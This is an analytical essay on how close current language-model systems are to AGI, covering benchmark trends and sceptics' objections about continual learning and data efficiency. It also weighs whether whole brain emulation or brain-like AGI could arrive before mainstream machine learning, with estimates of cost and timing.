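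Small differences in the growth rate also produce large differences in the forecast after two years. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every four months would give a horizon of about 23 working weeks by March 2028, OpenAI's target date. The older rate of one doubling every seven months would give less than four working weeks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether an AI can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.50% around the time of release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained the 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the games. Astra scored 99.9%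 on the same day when it used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch released the original 50 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6% on these in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. A more important limit is that FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer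 can check, while mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

OpenAI has since begun publishing new research by its models. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it had expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* (2026) describes results on 372 mathematics problems, followed by work in physics and computer science. One manuscript suggests that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists believe, is false. The hypothesis sets a limit on how quickly any program can solve certain hard problems. If the proof is correct, the discovery is much bigger than OpenAI expected for 2026, but outside experts have not confirmed it.

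Overall progress doesn't seem to be slowing. The best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

### Sceptical predictions that have failed

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so no LLM would ever learn this, however powerful. Within about a year, LLMs could answer such questions. He was probably right that few people write such things down, but wrong about how much a model could infer from what they do write.

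He also made a mathematical argument that LLMs could not produce long, correct answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that *n* tokens in a row are all acceptable is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

Even if *e* is only 0.01%, the formula gives a 37% chance of a correct answer for 10,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 100,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from errors. An agent can recover from many errors by running its program, seeing it fail and fixing it. Such agents now complete jobs that take a person hours.

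In March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but progress did not stop. He can fairly reply that today's best systems also run programs and use other symbolic tools, as he had recommended, though LLMs learned to use these tools within the mainstream approach. Another of his predictions has held up better. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029, and one of his five tests was whether an AI could work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Models can hardly load a dishwasher in simulation, so they are a long way from passing that test.

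Some people who did not doubt AGI in general also underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would need at least several years to solve the hardest FrontierMath problems then available. Less than two years later, a model had solved nearly all the problems in a harder tier that Epoch added after his prediction.

So it is no longer reasonable to claim that LLM-based systems can't do research-level mathematics or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But these tests hardly address Sutton's objection, which is about what happens after training.

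### Benchmarks and ordinary research work

OpenAI's own figures look less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

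These agents succeeded less than half the time at tasks of two to four hours, although METR had already estimated in March that one model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing, because the time horizon of OpenAI's models at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

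He is right that benchmarks are neater than real work, but the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. METR's times are for skilled people who don't know the project. A small METR comparison in 2025 found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers. At that ratio, a 16-hour METR task would take a maintainer between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff, this could explain much of the gap. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they delegated harder work as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the progress.

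The amount of work AI agents do is a poor measure of how much they achieve. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures running time, not how many researchers the agents could replace. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct.

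In a more striking experiment, Anthropic had its agents work on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between a strong model supervised only by the weak one and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

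Choosing problems is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is better evidence of progress, though it also relies on Claude's grading.

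At OpenAI, people still had nearly all the main ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited every central idea they named to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is weak evidence that AI is becoming more original, because it relies on a few people's memories of who thought of what.

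### Learning on the job

Sceptics most often say that current systems lack continual learning. A company normally fixes an LLM's weights after training and gives every customer the same model. Whatever the model learns during a conversation exists only in its context, the text it can currently read. It can save notes and read them later, but doing so doesn't change its weights. An accountant who joins a firm may also take notes, but after a year she has developed skills and a sense of what looks suspicious that she couldn't fully write down.

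Developers can't simply keep training the network on each new experience, because new learning tends to overwrite old learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces this problem, which is one reason companies usually retrain a model in large batches instead of after every conversation.

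Notes may be good enough. GPT-6 Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness that managed its context differently, with no change to its weights. If better software around a model can make that much difference, some failures that look like an inability to learn may be failures to keep track of information.

But those games are short. Byrnes argues that people can build new fields over years and generations, starting without any textbook, and that this requires lasting changes to the learner. A model could record every new idea in its notes, but the ideas would have to be simple enough for the unchanged network to understand and use. Similarly, a person who has never studied mathematics can't do research in geometry just by keeping an excellent textbook beside her.

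It is hard to tell how much this limits LLMs. Their weights already contain much of mathematics and science, so they may get much further with notes than her example suggests. One test would be to have an agent work for a year, without retraining, at a job it initially does badly. If it became as good as an experienced employee, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, while if it stopped improving after a few weeks, however good its notes, that would support him.

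### A child's words and a model's tokens

LLMs also need far more language than people do. American children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026) reports LeCun's estimate that a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 15 to 22.5 trillion words, so

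15 trillion ÷ 100 million = 150,000, and 22.5 trillion ÷ 100 million = 225,000.

An LLM therefore reads at least 150,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. One explanation is that the brain has a much better learning algorithm. This is close to what Sutskever means when he says that models generalise badly, and it is a good reason to look for the brain's method.

Another explanation is that children have sources of information other than language. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes per second:

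16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

At three bytes per token, the LLM's text takes up 60 to 90 terabytes. By this measure, the child has received more data than the model, and the brain may not be an especially efficient learner. LeCun uses the comparison to argue that AI should learn from the physical world. The comparison also weakens the argument for copying the brain, because the remedy might be to train existing kinds of network on more video.

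Bytes are a crude measure, though, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what she saw a moment before, while each page of text usually contains something new. Children blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn language and can become scientists. They still learn from touch, hearing and other people, but their success makes it unlikely that the volume of sensory data explains most of the gap.

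People also say that evolution gives the brain a head start. That head start can't include much stored knowledge, because natural selection preserves only about 64 megabytes of the genome, roughly a millionth of the data in the LLM's training text. It could include good learning rules, useful inborn drives and a brain structure suited to the world. But those are largely what people mean by a better algorithm, so the two explanations overlap, and someone building AGI would face a similar search in either case.

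Experiments with small models show that part of the gap is avoidable. For the BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition, Alex Warstadt and colleagues invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. The best entries did better on the competition's language tests than a model trained on trillions. But those tests covered grammar and fairly simple understanding, not science, and the winning models went through their training text many times.

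Poor sample efficiency may not prevent LLMs from reaching AGI, because a company can train one model on the world's text and then copy it. Sample efficiency matters more when little data exists, as in a new science or a job that only a few people do. The supply of text is also limited. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers might exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. With reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its own attempts without more human text, most easily where a computer can check the answer.

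### Founding a billion-dollar company

Byrnes's test for long projects is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without people directing it. This requires most of the abilities that benchmarks don't test. A founder has to decide what to sell, persuade people who may be lying to her, notice after six months that the plan was wrong, and learn things about her customers that nobody has written down. Her decisions aren't graded automatically, and feedback can take years.

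In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month, while people restocked the shelves. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss and lost money overall. Newer models with better tools did much better in a second trial later that year. The first failure is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though running a shop for a few weeks is much less demanding than Byrnes's test.

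His test is best understood as proof of AGI, not as a minimum requirement. Few people have built a company that large, and nobody would say the rest lack general intelligence. An AI might also fail because it can't legally sign contracts, or succeed through luck. A fairer minimum standard for AGI would be running a project for a year with as much supervision as an ordinary employee gets.

A rough extrapolation shows why people disagree about how soon an AI might pass. If the founder's own work takes five years at 2,000 hours a year, the AI's time horizon must grow from 12 hours to 10,000, which takes about 9.7 doublings. It would reach that length around May 2029 if it doubles every four months, or around October 2031 if it doubles every seven. These dates allow the AI to fail half the time. They also assume that one trend covers both software tasks with clear goals and years of dealing with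 other people, which sceptics dispute.

### What would follow if LLMs stalled

Anthropic itself describes a possible future in which progress stalls. More computing power and data might not give AI the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also hold AI back. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

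Even if LLMs stall, AGI may not come from studying the brain. LeCun favors world models that learn from video, Marcus favors neural networks combined with symbolic reasoning, and Sutton favors agents that learn from their own experience. Some of these might be brain-like in Byrnes's sense, but none requires reverse-engineering the cortex.

Ruling out the mainstream route would still make brain-like AGI more likely to come first. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that mainstream machine learning gets there first, 15% to brain-like AGI, 15% to everything else, and 10% to AGI never arriving. If she then becomes certain that the mainstream route will fail, and keeps her other beliefs in proportion, the probability for brain-like AGI becomes

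15% ÷ (15% + 15% + 10%) = 37.5%.

That is 2.5 times the earlier figure, but still below 50%. The reason for the failure also matters. If LLMs stalled because they couldn't keep learning, the brain would be an obvious place to look for a solution, but a global chip shortage would hold back many other approaches too.

A further objection is that LLMs are the main reason people expect AGI soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding its learning algorithm, and a stall in LLM progress would not make their work easier. One reply is that a stall would free thousands of AI researchers and a great deal of money for other approaches. That would make a discovery more likely, though investors might also leave the field, as they have after earlier disappointments.

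Byrnes also argues that people should prepare for brain-like AGI even if they expect LLMs to get there first. When someone told him that there was no guarantee recent progress would continue, Byrnes agreed but replied that a guarantee was the wrong threshold for taking a risk seriously. Preparing makes sense if

p × B > C,

where *p* is the probability of the event, *B* is how much the preparation would help if it happened, and *C* is what the preparation costs. If *B* is 100 times *C*, preparing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. Someone who gives brain-like AGI a 5% chance and someone who gives it 60% should then both prepare, so agreeing with Byrnes about preparation is no reason to share his forecast.

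## Whether emulation could arrive before other kinds of AGI

Someone can believe that whole brain emulation will work one day and still expect another kind of AGI to arrive first. Researchers tend to expect another kind first, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* One reason is that LLMs are improving much faster than brain scanning. Another argument, which would apply even if LLMs stalled, is that people trying to emulate a brain would make brain-like AGI possible before they finished.

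### Why brain-like AGI might come first

Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, and warned that a push for emulation might first produce AI that imitates only some features of the cortex. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had raised the same possibility in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion*. The argument goes roughly like this:

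1. Emulators need working models of the brain's parts before they can emulate a whole person.
2. Those models will reveal how the brain learns, or at least let people copy the parts that do the learning.
3. An AGI doesn't have to match any particular person, so AI developers can use this knowledge immediately and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering.
4. They will therefore probably build brain-like AGI before anyone completes an emulation.

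Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that people trying to emulate a brain will have to understand its algorithms to succeed. He expects a working emulation to look like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and variables named "value function" or "prediction error", that loads one person's memories and beliefs from a scan. He doesn't expect a program to work if it is just an enormous list of neurons with their properties and connections. Anyone able to write the first kind of program could leave out the scan, train the algorithms from scratch and get brain-like AGI. He thinks that any period with emulations but no other brain-like AGI would last a couple of years at most, barring strange events.

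One of his examples is how nursing mothers release milk. Every few minutes during suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. Researchers needed decades to reproduce these pulses in a model of the individual cells, partly because the cells release signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive them. A programmer who only wanted the result could write an instruction to release a pulse every few minutes. In another example, a new taste starts chemical changes in neurons that last for three to eight hours, which seems to be how animals learn to avoid food that later made them sick. A laboratory that tracked each neuron's inputs for only a few seconds could not make sense of the neurons' behaviour.

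These examples show that building a brain from its cells up is hard, but several of them come from the hypothalamus, which Byrnes thinks an AGI could mostly do without. They would matter more if the cortex depended on equally strange mechanisms, and Byrnes suspects it sometimes does. For example, he thinks people find it easier to use an idea they last thought about three hours ago than one from yesterday, and a model that left out slow chemical changes might lose this effect.

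### Whether partial data reveals the principles

The second step of the argument assumes that partial knowledge of the brain quickly becomes useful to AI developers. The roundworm's wiring diagram is evidence against this, because no important AI method has come from it in forty years. None has come from the map of mouse visual cortex either. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation could be useful much earlier for other purposes, such as better brain–computer interfaces, but expresses scepticism that it would help anyone build more human-like AI.

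However, the worm isn't good evidence that emulation would come first, because researchers haven't produced a working copy from its wiring diagram either. Emulation can come first only if researchers get a copy to work without learning anything that AI developers could use to build AGI sooner. The fruit fly feeding model is a small example of this, since it worked fairly well and AI developers learned little from it. But the model can't learn, as an AGI would have to.

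This requirement strengthens the argument for brain-like AGI. A scan of an adult's cortex would mostly show what the person had learned, so it might reveal little about the learning algorithm. To make the copy learn, emulators would also have to find the rules by which its synapses change. AI developers could use those rules, without understanding why they work, to build a generic cortex, give it some basic drives and train it from scratch without scanning anyone.

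Such a system would be expensive, but perhaps no more expensive than a scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by a user of the online forum LessWrong called djbinder, estimates that running a human-sized emulation would cost about $40,000 per hour, at up to five times the speed of a brain. At top speed, an artificial childhood of 105,000 waking hours would take

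105,000 ÷ 5 = 21,000 hours, or about 2.4 years, and 21,000 × $40,000 = $840 million.

The memo estimates that scanning a human brain with an optimised version of current methods would cost roughly $4 billion. Raising a generic brain could therefore cost less than copying an educated one, but it would need a simulated world that ran five times faster than the real one, and the first attempt would probably fail.

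The company Flourish is testing whether brain data can be turned into AI. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its funding in June. The company is looking for what *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* calls the fundamental algorithm of thought, and hopes to use it for AI that needs less energy and keeps learning. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays a Wired article, says Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of cells that may be the cortex's basic units. Flourish expects the full project to take seven to ten years.

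RBC-Ukraine also repeats a claim that a fruit fly's neural network proved ten times as efficient as a transformer. It doesn't say what the researchers measured, so the claim is weak evidence that the plan will work. But Flourish does show that people will pay to turn brain data into AI before anyone can emulate a person. By the memo's estimate, emulation receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, $500 million would fund it for more than a decade.

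### Hanson's case for emulation first

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known person to have taken the opposite order seriously. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated people, he argued that ordinary AI might take centuries. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. They typically said 5–10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take

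20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years to 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

Hanson thought emulation could arrive within about a century, because it needs better scanners, cheaper computers and good models of brain cells, but no new theory of intelligence. Byrnes quotes his argument that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. Hanson points out that engineers have made artificial ears and eyes without reproducing all the biology. He expected scientists to understand how individual brain cells handle signals within a thousand years at the latest, but that doesn't show that emulation will come soon.

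Artificial ears are a weaker precedent than they seem, because a cochlear implant sends a crude signal to a living brain, which spends months learning to interpret it. An emulation would have no living brain to compensate for errors. Byrnes's examples also suggest that signals in brain cells are less isolated than Hanson thought, since hormones and changes in gene activity can alter a neuron's responses for hours.

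Hanson's argument about AI has aged worse. The researchers he asked were guessing the distance to a goal that nobody knew how to reach, and he published the book a year before the transformer was introduced. He remained sceptical of short AI timelines after ChatGPT appeared. But anyone defending his view that emulation will come first now has to explain why systems that prove new theorems are still centuries from AGI, or argue that emulation will arrive much sooner than he thought.

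David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, took the second approach in 2023, when he presented a plan that he said might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. He discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, who had both written about emulation, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* No one has offered anything close to unlimited funding, so the date is a guess about what a crash programme could do.

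### Emulation as a hedge

Randal Koene of Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues for emulation as a hedge, even if another route to AGI is more likely to get there first. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the computation used for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow more than ten-billion-fold over the 2020s. Growth should then slow sharply, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may take a long time.

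Koene adds that in this case AGI would depend on new ideas, which may have to come from studying the brain. He wants researchers to study whole brains because intelligence may depend on how different regions work together. He also wants them to reproduce real circuits from detailed scans, so that they can follow one thought from beginning to end and check their explanation of it.

This is a good reason to fund some brain research, but it doesn't support the view that emulation will come first. Koene wants emulation research mainly for the ideas AI developers could take from it. If that research works as he hopes, someone will probably use those ideas to build brain-like AGI before a human emulation is ready, as Bostrom warned.

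### The 2026 memo

In a memo on whether emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer, djbinder quotes Schons, who guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. These dates assume that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. Schons says the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years. djbinder considers even this optimistic, believing that Schons has in mind a generic brain whose synapses don't change.

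The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that emulation will almost certainly come later. Readers who disagree with that AGI forecast can still use the memo's dates for emulation. If emulation can't arrive before 2048, it can come first only if no other AGI exists by then. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10% can't consistently give emulation more than a 10% chance of being first. The chance should be lower still, because emulation might arrive after 2048 or never work. More pessimistic forecasts for emulation reduce it further. A commenter in *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant* guesses that emulation is about 100 years away, but thinks AGI that uses the brain's algorithms is much closer.

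According to the memo, early emulations would also be too expensive to compete well. Each would need about 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If one cost $40,000 per hour to run and thought one to five times as fast as a human, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional might charge $200. An emulation could therefore be the first AGI and still have little economic effect until it became much cheaper.

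The memo's estimate of how much good early funding would do is more speculative. It assumes that emulations matter only if governments halt AI development, and that they take *T* months to build after AI reaches roughly AGI level. Suppose the halt has a constant probability *h* of collapsing each month, and that early funding brings emulation forward by Δ months. The funding helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months, which has a probability of about

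hΔe^(−hT).

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the memo's guess for a $100 million investment, it comes to 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that a halt would be politically possible in that case, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrived in time:

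0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points.

The memo concludes that spending on emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective, though a much smaller investment of around $10 million might be. The author made many of the calculations with Claude and describes them as rough. Changing both 10% guesses to 50% would make the estimated benefit 25 times larger. But the conclusion that emulation comes after AGI doesn't depend on any of these guesses about emulation's value.

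### If AI development stopped

A long halt to AI development could let emulation arrive before other kinds of AGI. The halt in the memo's calculation begins after AI has nearly or fully reached AGI, so emulation researchers would have powerful tools, but emulation couldn't come first if AGI already existed. A halt that began well before AGI would have to last much longer. If emulation needed another 20 years and the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the probability of the halt lasting long enough would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 10% chance of collapse each year, it would be about 12%.

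The halt would also have to cover small experiments and published theory, because brain-like AGI might come from them. These are much harder to police than large training runs, which governments can limit fairly easily because large data centres are hard to hide. A limit on computing power could even favour brain-like AGI over emulation, because an emulation needs thousands of chips while an efficient brain-like program might need only a few. And since an emulation of a capable person would be AGI, a ban on AGI would need an exception for emulation.

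A halt would therefore help emulation most if it stopped both mainstream AI and research into the brain's learning algorithms, but allowed scanning and cell modelling to continue. That line would be hard to draw, because emulation requires knowing how synapses learn. It could be easier if researchers mapped the brain first and studied learning last, because they would then finish most of the expensive work before making the discoveries most useful to AI developers.

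### If AI speeds up neuroscience

AI already helps emulation researchers by tracing neurons through microscope images, and future systems could also design experiments and build models. But brain emulation involves a lot of physical work. In the Asimov Press essay on emulation, Schons expects AI to speed up some stages enormously but doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

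The memo estimates the minimum time for emulation by assuming that AGI arrives tomorrow and does all the thinking. Researchers would still need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons respond and change, because they would have to grow the neurons in batches that take one to three months each. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 months more. The total is 7 to 20 months if the stages follow one another and nothing goes badly wrong. The memo says it could easily take more than a year.

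In this scenario another kind of AGI comes first, because an AI that can run such a research programme on its own can already do new science and carry out long projects. Emulation could still come first if AI became good enough to speed up neuroscience greatly but then stalled before reaching AGI. However, the same tools would also help people trying to find the brain's learning algorithm, as well as AI researchers, who can test many ideas within hours without waiting for neurons to grow.

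### Training networks on brain recordings

Researchers might also be able to do without both the complete map and the theory by recording what brains do and training an ordinary neural network to do the same. A commenter on Byrnes's post says a group at an emulation workshop discussed this idea as "lo-fi uploading". The commenter suggests recording a mouse with cameras and sensors in its enclosure and more sensors on its body, then training a network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's weights from brain scans, so that a scan of another brain could be turned into a working model.

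*Thoughts on Uploading*, by someone who moved from neuroscience to AI, similarly treats copying a person's behaviour as a machine-learning problem. It says that getting 80% of the way is relatively straightforward, but that getting further is much harder because the copy would also need the person's memories. Those memories may not matter for AGI. It matters more whether the network could learn and solve new problems as the person does, and a network could imitate someone for a minute without being able to do either.

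Companies have begun to build large models of brain data, though mostly for purposes other than AGI. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes Hemispheric, whose six-billion-parameter model, Descartes, reads brain activity from outside the skull. The company wants to make reading the brain as routine as a blood test, a goal far from training an AI to think.

Brain recordings might still improve an LLM by providing some information about how people reach an answer, which text often omits. The main difficulty is getting enough good data. Even Stanford's planned scans would cover only about 13% as many hours as one 18-year-old has been awake, and they would not show individual neurons. LLM developers can already get step-by-step reasoning from text and reward a model for correct answers without scanning anyone.

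AGI produced this way would count as mainstream machine learning with an unusual source of data, unless the network also learned by the brain's main principles or reproduced the causes of activity in a particular brain. Someone who predicted that mainstream methods would reach AGI first could then be right about the method, but wrong if they also predicted that neuroscience would contribute nothing.
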